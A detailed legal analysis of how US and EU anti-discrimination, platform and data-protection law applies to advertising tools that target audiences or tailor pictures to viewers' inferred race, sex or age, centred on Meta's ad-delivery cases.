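US law restricts how advertisers of homes, jobs and credit may use a person's race, sex or age, even if the viewer consents. Courts have treated what an advertisement's pictures convey separately from who sees the advertisement. This was easy with newspapers, because every reader saw the same picture. When a tool adapts the picture to the viewer, what the picture conveys depends on who sees it, and no court seems to have ruled on such a tool.

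### What a housing advertisement may show

The Fair Housing Act of 1968 bans any home sale or rental advertisement that "indicates any preference, limitation, or discrimination" based on race, colour, religion, sex, disability, family status or national origin (42 U.S.C. 3604(c)). The ban covers anyone who makes or publishes such an advertisement, or causes someone else to. It also covers small landlords who are exempt from most of the Act, such as an owner who lives in one of a building's four flats.

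A photograph can indicate a preference without any words. In *Ragin v. New York Times* (1991), Black readers and a fair housing group complained that the paper's property advertisements had shown thousands of people over 20 years, almost none of them Black. They said white models usually played the residents, while the few Black models were mostly doormen, maintenance staff, entertainers or children. They also said the advertisements matched models to neighbourhoods, using all-white models for homes in white areas and, in a few cases, all-Black models for homes in Black areas.

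The federal appeals court in New York let the case go ahead. It asked whether an advertisement would suggest to an ordinary reader that the housing was meant for people of a particular race. The ordinary reader is neither the most suspicious person nor the most insensitive. The advertiser's intent can be evidence, but a reader who sues can win without proving intent.

The appeals court that covers Ohio took a narrower view the same year, in *Housing Opportunities Made Equal v. Cincinnati Enquirer*. It held that a single advertisement with a few white models doesn't by itself indicate a racial preference. It also refused to hold the newspaper liable for the combined effect of advertisements from many separate businesses. That reasoning is less of an obstacle to a claim against one advertiser over its own campaign. In *Saunders v. General Services Corporation* (1987), a Virginia court had ruled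 against an apartment company whose brochure showed almost exclusively white people.

In a 1989 rule, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) advised advertisers who used models in a campaign to represent the area's majority and minority groups reasonably and to show them as social equals. It also warned against the "selective use" of models, such as running a campaign in media that cater to one racial group with no complementary campaign for others. HUD removed the rule in 1996 as part of a wider effort to cut back its regulations.

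The old rule doesn't clearly settle whether matching is acceptable. A landlord who shows each group its own version of an ad has a complementary campaign for each group. But the rule was also meant to make ads show that the housing was open to everyone, and someone who sees only people of their own race doesn't get that message.

### Job and credit advertisements

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans job advertisements that indicate a preference based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A separate law bans similar advertisements that disfavour workers aged 40 and over. Employers can ask for one sex if the job truly requires it, but never for one race. These bans cover employers, employment agencies and unions rather than everyone who publishes an advertisement.

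An employer can also break the law by hiding a job advertisement from people because of their sex or age. In 2019, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission found reasonable cause to believe that seven employers had discriminated by keeping job advertisements on Facebook from women, older workers or both.

The main law for credit is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Its Regulation B forbids lenders to discourage people from applying because of their race, sex, age or similar traits. For years, the official commentary listed the choice of models as one way an advertisement could suggest exclusion. In 2022, the Justice Department and the CFPB accused Trident Mortgage, a Philadelphia-area lender, of avoiding minority neighbourhoods, and cited marketing that featured mainly white people.

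In April 2026, the CFPB narrowed the rule. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), it now focuses on statements of intent to discriminate, and no longer on the bad impression an advertisement leaves or on encouraging statements aimed at particular groups. A car lender that shows Black viewers pictures of Black borrowers would probably argue that the pictures are encouragement, which is a much better defence under the new rule. A mortgage lender must still comply with the Fair Housing Act, which separately bans discrimination in home loans.

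### From Facebook's targeting menus to its delivery system

The law on who sees an advertisement developed largely through disputes with Facebook. ProPublica reported in 2016 that advertisers could use Facebook's tools to discriminate. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Meta Reaches Settlement Regarding Housing Ads* describes Facebook menus that included race, religion and age, and a map on which advertisers could draw a red line around an area to exclude the people who lived there.

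In March 2019, Facebook settled with the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), the American Civil Liberties Union and the Communications Workers of America. It agreed to stop housing, job and credit advertisers from targeting people by age, gender or ZIP code, as Housing Online reported. HUD charged Facebook with housing discrimination the same month. HUD's case also covered how Facebook itself delivered ads, a problem that restricting advertisers couldn't fix.

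*Discrimination through optimization* (2019) supported HUD's concern with experiments. An advertisement's budget and content each affected who saw it on Facebook, and real job and housing advertisements reached audiences skewed by sex and race even when the targeting was neutral. Kaplan and colleagues later showed that the face in an advertisement could skew its audience on its own.

In April 2019, Facebook chose to have a federal court hear the charge. The Justice Department sued the company, by then called Meta, on 21 June 2022, in its first case about algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act. *United States v. Meta* challenged three parts of the advertising system:

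- Targeting options that let advertisers choose or exclude people by protected characteristics.
- A tool that found users who resembled an advertiser's existing customers, and could consider race, religion and sex in doing so.
- Delivery algorithms that relied partly on such traits to decide who in the target audience actually saw the advertisement.

The Justice Department alleged disparate treatment, claiming that Meta intentionally classified users by protected characteristics and designed algorithms that relied on them. It also alleged disparate impact, claiming that the algorithms affected groups differently. Meta denied wrongdoing and settled the day the suit was filed. It paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, and stopped using the lookalike tool for housing. No court decided whether the allegations were right, so the case shows what the government was willing to argue in 2022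 but isn't a precedent on ad delivery.

### How the Variance Reduction System works

Meta also agreed to change how it delivers housing advertisements. It built the Variance Reduction System, which tries to make the people who see an advertisement resemble the people who could have seen it. The Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) defines the two audiences, and Austin (2023), in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*, describes how the system compares them:

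1. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen any advertisement on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. Each person counts in proportion to how many they saw.
2. Once enough people have seen the housing advertisement, the system measures the make-up of its actual audience. It takes sex from users' profiles and estimates race with BISG, the surname-and-address method.
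3. It compares the two audiences and adjusts delivery to reduce the difference.
4. It measures again and keeps adjusting for as long as the campaign runs.

Suppose 500 men each saw 40 advertisements last month and 500 women each saw 60. Women are half of the eligible people but received 30,000 of the 50,000 showings, so the baseline is 60% women. If women then receive 45% of the showings of an advertisement for a flat, the gap is 15 percentage points, and the system should try to show it to more women.

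Meta uses the race estimates only for groups, and adds random noise so that nobody can work out an individual's race from the totals. Some of BISG's errors cancel out in a large group, but not those that consistently affect one group, such as Black people in wealthy neighbourhoods.

An independent reviewer, Guidehouse, checked the results every four months. The table shows its first results for housing advertisements with more than 1,000 showings.

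| Gap between the two audiences | Target share of advertisements | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% or less | 82.6% | 89.7% |
| Sex, 5% or less | 73.2% | 81.6% |
| Estimated race, 10% or less | 72.2% | 77.2% |
| Estimated race, 5% or less | 54.3% | 56.7% |

Meta met every target, but the racial gap was still above 10% for more than a fifth of these advertisements. The Justice Department announced higher targets for the end of 2023. These covered most housing advertisements and required a gap of 10% or less for 91.7% of them by sex and 81.0% by estimated race. By October 2023, Meta had extended the system to US job and credit advertisements, although the settlement required it only for housing. Guidehouse verified in its fifth report that Meta had complied from May to August 2024.

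Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, argues that Meta could meet such targets without giving people fairer access. The targets count showings rather than people. If 100 men each see a housing advertisement once and one woman sees it 100 times, the measured gap is zero. Meta could also close a gap by showing the advertisement to fewer men, which wouldn't help any women. And because small and large advertisements count equally, it could meet the targets by correcting mainly the small ones. Ebadolahi also objects that the system raises advertisers' costs and that outsiders lack the data to audit it fully. These flaws don't prove that Meta exploited the targets.

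The settlement can also miss matched pictures, because it measures who sees an advertisement but not which picture each person sees. Suppose the eligible audience is half white and half Black, and an advertisement shows white tenants to 500 white viewers and Black tenants to 500 Black viewers. The overall audience is balanced, so the system would find a problem only if it measured each version separately. It would then find a gap of 50 percentage points for each version, and correcting those gaps would largely undo the matching.

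### What happened when court oversight was due to end

Under the settlement, the court kept its authority over the case for four years, until 27 June 2026, and the government promised not to sue Meta over the same matters during that time. The Justice Department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc*, was last updated in January 2025. Neither side seems to have announced an extension, a replacement or a final assessment, so oversight probably ended on schedule. It is unclear whether Meta still runs the system to the same standard.

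Meta's limits on advertisers appear to still be in force. Meta's *Special Ad Categories*, updated in May 2026, bars US housing, job and finance advertisers from targeting a gender, an age range or any area with a radius of less than 15 miles. ConductAtlas (2026), an automated tracker of company policies, compared the 28 June and 1 August versions of a Meta help page on these advertisements. It found two altered sentences, and the change it displayed was trivial.

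Meta's *2026 Out-Of-Cycle Changes* (2026) describes "creative audience pairing", a feature introduced in October that lets advertisers attach an age and gender to a whole advertisement or to a single picture or video within it. This makes matching a picture to the viewer's age and sex an ordinary setting. If Meta applies its existing limits consistently, housing, job and finance advertisers can't use the feature, but Meta doesn't confirm this in the announcement.

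### The federal position on disparate impact

A renter who can't prove that a company meant to treat races differently may need to bring a disparate impact claim. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court confirmed that the Fair Housing Act allows these claims. The renter has to identify a policy that caused the inequality, since unequal figures alone aren't enough, and the company can defend a policy that serves a valid purpose.

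The federal government has since turned against disparate-impact claims. In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 directed agencies to remove disparate impact from their rules and enforcement. The National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) reports that HUD now prioritizes claims of intentional discrimination and has revoked some earlier guidance.

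In January 2026, HUD proposed removing its housing rule on disparate impact and leaving the question to the courts (HUD, 2026). In August it added proposals about organisations that receive HUD funding and reopened the comment period for 60 days, so the housing rule's removal was still a proposal. In December 2025, the Justice Department had removed disparate impact from its own rules for organisations it funds. Those funding rules come from a different law and wouldn't apply to most private advertisers.

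Removing HUD's rule wouldn't end disparate-impact claims in housing, because *Inclusive Communities* interprets the Act itself. Georgetown Law's *What HUD’s Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* also cites appeals court decisions that allow these claims. But without the rule, judges would have less guidance, and different courts might set different tests.

The CFPB's April 2026 rule on credit, which took effect on 21 July, removed the "effects test", the passage in Regulation B that supported disparate-impact claims. In *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, NCLC traces that passage to 1977 and objects that the CFPB is rejecting decades of consistent law. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), it is unclear whether courts will agree with the CFPB's reading.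 The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows these claims. For now, a mortgage applicant has a much firmer basis for a disparate-impact claim than someone applying for a car loan. Job applicants also have a firm basis, because Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991.

Several protections don't depend on these rules. Intentional discrimination is still illegal, the ban on advertisements that indicate a preference is part of the Fair Housing Act, and private groups can sue to enforce both prohibitions. States also have their own laws. NFHA (2026) reported in September that 14 state attorneys general had promised to keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections.

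Enforcement is weaker than these laws suggest, though. NFHA's *2026 Fair Housing Trends Report* (2026) counts 20,805 housing complaints handled by private groups and the Justice Department in 2025, down from 24,001 in 2024. NFHA argues that discrimination hasn't fallen, and reports that federal attempts to cut funding forced some groups to close temporarily and most to reduce services. NFHA represents those groups, so it has an interest in the argument, but such cutbacks would plausibly reduce the number of complaints recorded.

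HUD's reasoning also makes a second Variance Reduction System unlikely under the present administration. HUD argues that disparate-impact rules push organisations into "racial balancing". A system that estimates viewers' race and adjusts delivery to even out the audience is open to the same criticism.

### One flat, two sets of tenants

Suppose a landlord uses an AI tool to advertise an apartment. The tool guesses each viewer's race from their name and address. It shows pictures of white tenants to viewers it takes to be white, and pictures of Black tenants to viewers it takes to be Black. The rent, description and application form are the same for everyone.

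A claim that the pictures indicate a racial preference would be uncertain. A Black viewer who sees Black tenants has no obvious reason to feel unwelcome, and a white viewer who sees a white couple may not notice anything unusual. In Ohio, one such picture would almost certainly not be enough to support the claim. A court might instead consider both pictures and how the tool chose between them. An ordinary reader who knew this would probably conclude that the landlord sorts people by race, but not necessarily that he prefers one race. No court has decided how much the ordinary reader should be assumed to know.

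The claim is stronger for people the tool misclassifies. BISG-style methods often mistake Black people for white, so some Black viewers would see only white tenants every time the advertisement appeared. If the landlord advertised many flats this way, those viewers would experience something close to what the readers in *Ragin* complained about.

A viewer could also allege disparate treatment, because the tool deliberately uses race. The landlord's friendly motive would be a weak defence, but the viewer would have to show that the Act covers the difference in treatment. The Act bans refusing to rent to people because of race, or giving them worse terms or services. It hasn't been tested on showing people different pictures of the same flat on the same terms. The claim would be strong if the tool also hid the advertisement from Black viewers, quoted them a higher rent or directed them to another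 building. Courts have long held that steering, or directing people to different homes by race, is illegal.

If the tool only optimised for clicks, a viewer would find it harder to prove intent. The Justice Department's argument against Meta might help if the algorithm used race or a close substitute for it. Otherwise the viewer would have to bring a disparate-impact claim and show that the matching caused a real disadvantage, such as fewer Black people learning about the flat or applying for it, and showing people different faces probably wouldn't count as one by itself.

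Matching the people in an ad to what viewers say about themselves is easier to defend if the viewers asked for it. If the landlord's website let anyone upload a photograph and see their own family in the living room, viewers wouldn't take the result as a sign of whom the landlord prefers. But if a viewer mentioned their race for another reason and the tool used it to choose which tenants to show, the landlord would still be treating viewers differently by race, even though the tool hadn't guessed the viewer's race.

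The landlord is the most obvious defendant, since he caused the advertisement to appear. He could be liable even if he never intended a preference. The company that sells the tool could also be liable, because the housing ban covers anyone who makes an advertisement. If a platform changed the tenants' faces without telling the landlord, as Snag said Meta did to Snag's models, he could argue that he didn't cause the altered version.

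A platform would probably rely on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally protects online services from liability for other people's content. That defence is weaker if the platform's own AI generated the pictures than if the landlord supplied both. In *Vargas v. Facebook* (2023), the federal appeals court in California let a renter's claim about Facebook's targeting tools go ahead because it regarded the tools as Facebook's own work. The ruling isn't binding on other cases and didn't involve generated pictures. *Equal Rights Center v. Meta* involves a related question under local law about the delivery of college advertisements.

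## US law on unequal service and free expression

Most matched pictures don't advertise a home, a job or a loan. If an AI assistant draws a doctor for an American user, or a shop gives its sales chatbot a different face for each customer, anyone who objects will probably have to rely on public accommodation law. That law requires businesses open to the public to serve everyone equally.

Title II of the federal Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers race, colour, religion and national origin, but not sex or age. It lists places such as hotels, restaurants and theatres, and courts have generally refused to apply it to purely online services. Some state and local laws are broader. Courts in Washington, D.C. and California have let people use such laws to challenge how Facebook chooses who sees an advertisement.

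### College advertisements in Washington, D.C.

In February 2025, the Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group, sued Meta in a D.C. court. Its *Complaint* (2025) alleges that Meta shows for-profit colleges' advertisements disproportionately to Black users and public colleges' advertisements disproportionately to white users. The group says that for-profit colleges often charge more and that their students are less likely to graduate. It argues that the practice deprives Black users of useful information about public colleges and stigmatises them as less able students.

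The main evidence is *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, which found larger racial gaps when college ads showed faces. The researchers suspected that Meta's system would learn from past enrolment, since Black students made up 25% of students at for-profit colleges and 14% at public ones. They also tested ads for three schools that had faced legal scrutiny over their marketing or recruitment. The audience for an ad for one of them, DeVry University, was about 52% Black, compared with 44% for a Colorado State University ad. The gap was statistically significant for two of the three schools. The study drew its audiences from North Carolina voter records, so the group may need further evidence about users in D.C.

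The first of the lawsuit's two claims is that Meta violated the D.C. Human Rights Act, which bans businesses from denying anyone "full and equal enjoyment" of their services because of actual or perceived race. The Act covers businesses that have no physical premises and charge nothing. The Equal Rights Center argues that Meta provides personalised advertisements as a service in exchange for users' data.

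The second claim is deception under D.C.'s consumer protection law. According to the group, Meta told users that it chose ads for their relevance and value but didn't reveal that race affected the choice.

On 24 July 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams let both claims go ahead. The D.C. Superior Court's *Order Denying Defendant’s Motion to Dismiss* rejects five arguments by Meta:

- Meta said the group hadn't identified the consumers it was suing for. Williams held that Black Facebook and Instagram users in D.C. were a clear enough class.
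- Meta wanted the court to apply a different section of the Human Rights Act, which bans advertisements indicating that a business will refuse to serve someone. Williams held that this section didn't apply, because the complaint was about how Meta distributed advertisements and not what they indicated.
- Meta said the complaint showed neither intentional discrimination nor an unjustified disparate impact. Williams found that it connected a specific practice, the delivery algorithm, to a racial disparity.
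- Meta said the group hadn't identified any misleading statements. Williams found several in the complaint, and noted that the group didn't have to prove that anyone had been misled.
- Meta claimed immunity under Section 230. Williams held that the alleged harm came from Meta's own steering, not from the content of the colleges' advertisements.

Williams was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so she had to assume the complaint's factual allegations were true. She decided only that they could amount to a violation, and Meta can still contest them. When she called the first claim an "archetypal allegation", she was describing how the group presented its case and made no finding about what Meta did. The order is a trial court's decision, so it doesn't bind other courts.

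Williams gave Meta until 14 August 2025 to answer the complaint. *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case* (Brody, 2025) described the case as pending that November. Neither a settlement nor a decision on the merits seems to have followed.

### What a plaintiff must show in California

Samantha Liapes, a 48-year-old woman without life insurance, sued Facebook for not showing her certain insurance advertisements. One, for example, went only to men aged 30 to 49, and another only to people aged 25 to 45. A trial court dismissed her case, but the California Court of Appeal revived it in September 2023 in *Liapes v. Facebook, Inc.*

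California's Unruh Civil Rights Act covers race, sex and, through court decisions, age. A plaintiff like Liapes has to show that:

1. the defendant is a business, which can be an online one;
2. she dealt with the business and personally experienced the discrimination;
3. the business denied her full and equal treatment;
4. it did so intentionally, because of a protected characteristic.

A disparate impact isn't enough under this Act, although it can help to prove intent. The court found that Liapes had alleged intent because Facebook's tools expressly used age and gender to decide who received advertisements. Intent didn't require hostility towards women, and a wish to make more money was no excuse. The court cited an earlier case in which a car wash broke the law by giving women a discount. A business may, however, offer a discount to anyone with a coupon, because any customer could get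 one.

Goldman (2023), in *Does California's Anti-Discrimination Law Ban Ad Targeting?*, objects that this reasoning could make almost any advertising targeted by age or gender illegal in California, even when the business has a good reason for it. In January 2024, the state's Supreme Court declined to review the decision, according to *Supreme Court of California Denies Facebook's Request to Review Liapes v. Facebook* (2024), an announcement by Outten & Golden, one of the law firms representing Liapes. Like the D.C. order, the decision only let the case continue.

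Under this reasoning, using a system that chooses faces based on viewers' guessed race would be intentional discrimination, if showing different faces counts as unequal treatment. An optimiser that uses only clicks would be much harder to challenge in California. The D.C. law is more useful against optimisers because it also bans practices with a discriminatory effect.

### Whether a different picture is worse service

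Liapes and the Black users in D.C. allegedly missed advertisements for something valuable. If two people ask for a picture of a doctor and each gets a good one, it is harder to say what either has lost.

Facebook similarly argued against Liapes that advertisers often run other versions of an advertisement for women and older people, with "different copy or graphics", so she might not have lost anything. The court refused to consider this argument so early in the case, partly because Liapes had alleged that no such versions existed. It therefore did not decide whether a version with different faces would have been equal service.

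Brody, who formerly led the legal team that developed the D.C. case, compares Meta's practice to "separate but equal" treatment on the railways. In *Henderson v. United States* (1950), the Supreme Court held that a railway couldn't restrict Black passengers' access to its dining car on the grounds that few of them used it. The Court wrote that average service to a group was "no answer to the particular passenger" the railway turned away. By the same logic, a company can't defend showing a Black viewer Black faces by pointing out that Black viewers click on them more often on average.

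The passenger in *Henderson* couldn't get a meal, but a viewer shown a matched picture still gets a picture. The comparison to that case is strongest when one version contains less information or a worse offer.

A viewer could also argue that being sorted by race is an injury in itself. In *Heckler v. Mathews* (1984), the Supreme Court recognised that unequal treatment can harm people by marking them as inferior, even if they lose no money. Like Hellman's account of demeaning treatment, this reasoning helps a viewer whose assistant draws people of her race mainly as cleaners much more than one who is shown a doctor of her own race.

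Personas can affect service more than pictures can. Suppose a phone shop's chatbot appears as a grandmother to customers it takes to be over 70, and as a young man to everyone else. If the two characters have the same information and offer the same prices, an older customer has only a weak complaint. But if the grandmother recommends only basic phones or never mentions a discount, the customer gets worse service because of age. A paired-account test of a persona should therefore record prices, recommendations and refusals as well as the character's apparent age, sex and race.

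The D.C. law covers perceived race as well as actual race, so a wrong guess would not be a defense for the company. A white customer whom the system classified as Black and charged more would also have a claim.

The deception claim may suit matched pictures better than the discrimination claim, because it doesn't require one picture to be worse than another. D.C. law bans leaving out a material fact if the omission tends to mislead. Users would have a strong case if a company told them that its assistant ignored their ethnic background, but the assistant used their surnames to choose faces. If the company had said nothing, users would have to show that the guess about their background mattered to their decision to use the assistant. The art gallery experiment offers some evidence that such guesses matter, since people were less interested in an advertisement when they learned that the company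 had inferred something about them.

### Section 230 and pictures a company makes itself

Section 230 protects a company from liability for other people's content, but not for content the company is even partly responsible for creating or developing. In a case about matched advertisements, a court would have to consider both who made the picture and who decided which viewer would see it.

Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, reports that in March 2026 a court denied Meta immunity in the *Bouck* case because Meta's generative AI had allegedly contributed to the text of advertisements. The plaintiffs later lost for an unrelated reason, when the court held that federal securities law barred their claims.

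Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch made a similar point in an oral argument, suggesting that generating new content goes beyond choosing or analysing other people's content and so falls outside Section 230 (GZERO Media, *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI*). Chris Cox, a former congressman who co-wrote the provision, also thinks it doesn't protect AI output, according to Brown's *Does Section 230 Protect AI*. Neither man's opinion binds a court, and Congress hasn't settled the question. Fortune (2025) reports that a Senate bill to deny AI companies immunity for what their systems generate failed after Senator Ted Cruz objected.

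Some lawyers think *Bouck* was wrong. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter argue that a generative tool is neutral because it works the same way whether or not the advertiser uses it for an illegal purpose. That defence is reasonable if an advertiser asks for a picture of a white family and the tool draws one. It is much less convincing if the advertiser supplies only a photograph of a shoe and the platform decides to add a Black customer for some viewers and a white customer for others.

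Courts disagree about whether Section 230 protects a platform's choice of who sees content. Williams held that the statute didn't protect the steering alleged in D.C., and the California court held that Facebook's use of age and gender made it partly a developer of the advertisements. But in *Suddeth*, another March 2026 ruling that Goldman discusses, a court granted Facebook immunity because the plaintiffs' case focused on algorithmic amplification. A viewer may therefore have a stronger claim over a face the platform generated than over its delivery of someone else's picture.

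Even a platform that eventually wins may face a long case. In August 2026, the federal appeals court that covers California ruled that Meta couldn't immediately appeal a judge's refusal to grant it immunity (Cope, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*). Cope criticises the ruling because it also exposes small services to expensive lawsuits.

### The First Amendment and casting by race

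The First Amendment limits the government's power to control speech, including through anti-discrimination law. The best-known case on casting by race is *Claybrooks v. ABC* (2012). Two Black men who had applied to star in the dating show *The Bachelor* sued the network and the producers because neither that show nor *The Bachelorette* had ever had a lead who wasn't white. They alleged that the producers feared interracial romances would put off white viewers.

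The men relied on a federal law that guarantees people of every race the same right to make contracts. A federal trial court in Tennessee dismissed the case. It reasoned that the choice of cast is part of a show's content, so using the law to control casting would control what the show expressed. The producers' right to choose their cast didn't depend on whether the court approved of their reasons.

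An AI company could argue that choosing a generated doctor's race is also casting. The argument would be strongest for an illustrated story or a fictional persona. It would also be a strong defence against a law requiring every picture to show a particular racial mix, because such a law would dictate content directly.

But *Claybrooks* was about who could appear on a show that every viewer saw in the same form. A viewer who objects to matching complains that the company used her race to decide which version she received. A cinema may show a film with an all-white cast, but it can't use customers' race to decide who gets to see it. Matching falls between these cases because the company both creates the content and sorts its audience.

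Advertising also has less protection than entertainment. Under *Central Hudson* (1980), the government can ban advertising that is misleading or promotes something illegal. It can restrict other advertising if the restriction directly serves a substantial public interest and is no broader than necessary. In *Pittsburgh Press* (1973), the Supreme Court let a city stop a newspaper from sorting job advertisements into columns for men and women. The appeals court in *Ragin* rejected the *New York Times*'s First Amendment defence of its property advertisements.

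Companies have some support from *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law restricting the use of doctors' prescribing records to market drugs. An advertiser could say that a ban on using viewers' data to choose faces is similar. A defender of the ban could reply that Vermont's law singled out particular marketers and messages, while public accommodation law applies to businesses in general. Goldman expects the reasoning in *Liapes* to raise First Amendment problems, but neither that decision nor the D.C. order addressed them.

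It is also uncertain whether a picture optimised for clicks expresses anything on the company's behalf. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's selection of posts under its own standards as expression. It didn't decide whether the same protection covers a feed that responds only to users' behaviour. A company whose staff never chose the faces would have trouble showing that they express a message of its own.

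The two defences can also undermine each other. If Meta told a court that a generated face was its own expression, Meta would have a harder time arguing that somebody else had provided the face. A federal appeals court reasoned similarly in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), holding that TikTok's recommendations were TikTok's own speech, so Section 230 didn't protect them.

### Rules aimed at AI output

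In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. As an example of what it opposes, it cites a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the founding fathers, much as Gemini had in 2024. The order doesn't mention matching people to viewers, and it applies to what the government buys, not to what companies offer the public.

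The order allows a model to produce an ideological judgement if the user asked for it or can easily see it. If an agency treated a racial adjustment as ideological, a hidden instruction to match faces to users could break the rule, but a match the user requested would probably be acceptable. It is less clear how the order applies to image models, because it defines the models it covers as those that answer in natural language.

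The White House budget office issued guidance on these purchases in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their procurement policies. Suppliers must provide documents such as a summary of the model's risks and limitations, and give users a way to report bad output. An agency could also ask for details of the system prompt, which might reveal an instruction to match faces to users but probably wouldn't reveal matching that resulted from optimisation.

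New York's rule on synthetic performers took effect in June 2026. Anyone who produces an advertisement must clearly disclose any AI-generated person they know it contains. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. The rule covers invented people, not recognisable performers. It exempts audio advertisements, and advertisements for films and games that use the synthetic person in the same way as the work itself.

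The disclosure doesn't tell viewers that the person was matched to them, and neither does any other label that says only "made with AI". The requirement applies only to producers who know about the synthetic person, so if Meta automatically replaced a brand's model with an invented one without telling the brand, the brand could say that it didn't know. New York would then have to argue that Meta had produced the advertisement.

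California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires operators to tell users that a persona is AI if a reasonable person might mistake it for a human. As with New York's rule, a company could comply without revealing that it had designed the persona around a guess about the user.

A Texas law that took effect the same month deals with discrimination more directly. It bans developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected group, but a disparate impact alone doesn't prove intent. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it. A company that deliberately gave Black customers a less helpful persona could face enforcement, but the law would rarely affect a system that matched faces to viewers only by optimising for clicks.

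## European law on inferred traits and tailored images

To tailor a picture to a viewer, a system infers the viewer's traits, uses them to choose the picture, and shows different people different results. In the EU, data protection law governs the inference, rules on advertising and AI govern its use, and equality law governs the result, so a company can comply at one step and still break the law at the next.

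Viewers have much more protection against guesses about race than against guesses about sex or age.

| Rule | Race | Sex | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra protection for sensitive data | Yes | No | No |
| Ban on profile-based ads on platforms | Yes | No | Only for minors |
| Ban on inferring the trait from faces or voices | Yes | No | No |
| EU equality law on goods and services | Yes | Yes, except advertising content | No |

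Hussain and Price live in Britain, which has left the EU. Britain kept its own versions of the older laws on data protection and equality, but the newer EU rules on platforms and AI don't protect viewers there.

### Guessing ethnic background

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Its Article 9 bans companies from processing special category data, which includes data revealing racial or ethnic origin, unless an exception applies. A company can often process ordinary personal data on the basis of its "legitimate interests", such as marketing, but Article 9 has no such exception.

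In *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (C-184/20, 2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that publishing the names of people's partners counts as processing special category data. A partner's name isn't sensitive in itself, but readers could deduce someone's sexual orientation from it. The case concerned a Lithuanian law that required heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests. An ethics commission published the declarations online, including partners' names. The ruling would be relevant if a company argued that Article 9 doesn't apply to surnames or postcodes because they don't state anyone's ethnicity.

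Article 9 refers to data "concerning" a person's sexual orientation, which suggests a direct link between the data and the trait, but the Court decided that a narrow reading would defeat the law's purpose. The argument is easier for ethnicity, because Article 9 refers to data "revealing" ethnic origin, and the Court accepted that this word covers data from which someone can deduce the trait. A system that uses a viewer's surname to infer that she is probably South Asian is therefore very likely to need an Article 9 exception.

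In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court added that the ban applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. Because intent is not required, an optimising platform would have a weaker defence if it argued that it never looked for anyone's race. But the data must still reveal the trait, and a record of the pictures a viewer clicks on may correlate with race too weakly to do so.

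Courts haven't decided how strongly data must correlate with a sensitive trait to count as special category data. A partner's name usually reveals a person's sexual orientation, while a postcode only makes one ethnic background more likely. If every correlation counted, all addresses would be special category data, and a courier would need an Article 9 exception to deliver a parcel. A more workable rule would treat a postcode as ordinary data when a company uses it for delivery, and as special category data when the company uses it to estimate ethnicity.

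The most useful exception is explicit consent. Mondaq's *CJEU Scope of Special Category Personal Data* predicts that the Lithuanian judgment could lead many more companies to ask for it. Consent has to cover the specific purpose, so permission to search someone's emails for a flight booking wouldn't be enough to tailor images to their inferred demographics.

Another, narrow exception covers data that people have clearly made public themselves. The privacy campaigner Maximilian Schrems had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public panel discussion, but according to Mondaq's *Data Protection Judgment in Case C-446/21*, the Court held that this didn't let Meta process other data about his orientation to personalise advertisements. By the same reasoning, a woman who mentions her Moroccan background in a public talk hasn't allowed an advertiser to search her browsing history for more signs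 of it.

These rules could change because the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that they were still under negotiation after a related set of AI amendments had become law.

### Guessing sex or age

Sex and age aren't special categories, so a company doesn't need an Article 9 exception to infer them. It still needs a legal basis, and the data must be necessary for the company's purpose. A French dispute about train tickets shows how strict the necessity requirement can be.

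SNCF Connect, which sells rail tickets online, made customers choose between "Monsieur" and "Madame", partly so that it could personalise its messages to them. Mousse, a campaigning association, complained to the French data protection authority, which rejected the complaint in 2021. Mousse then went to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, which asked the Court of Justice for guidance.

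The Court of Justice of the European Union's *GDPR and rail transport* (2025), a summary of the judgment, explains why two possible justifications were inadequate. A company may process data to carry out a contract only if the data are objectively indispensable for that purpose. SNCF Connect didn't need a customer's title, because it could sell them a ticket and address them with a generic greeting.

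The other justification was the company's legitimate interest in personalised messages. The Court held that this fails if the company didn't tell customers about that interest when it collected the data, if it used more data than strictly necessary, or if customers' rights outweighed the interest, which they could where there was a risk of discrimination based on gender identity. The Conseil d'État's *SNCF Connect must make the collection of titles optional* reports the result in France. The French court also found that offering some services by gender doesn't justify asking every passenger for a title.

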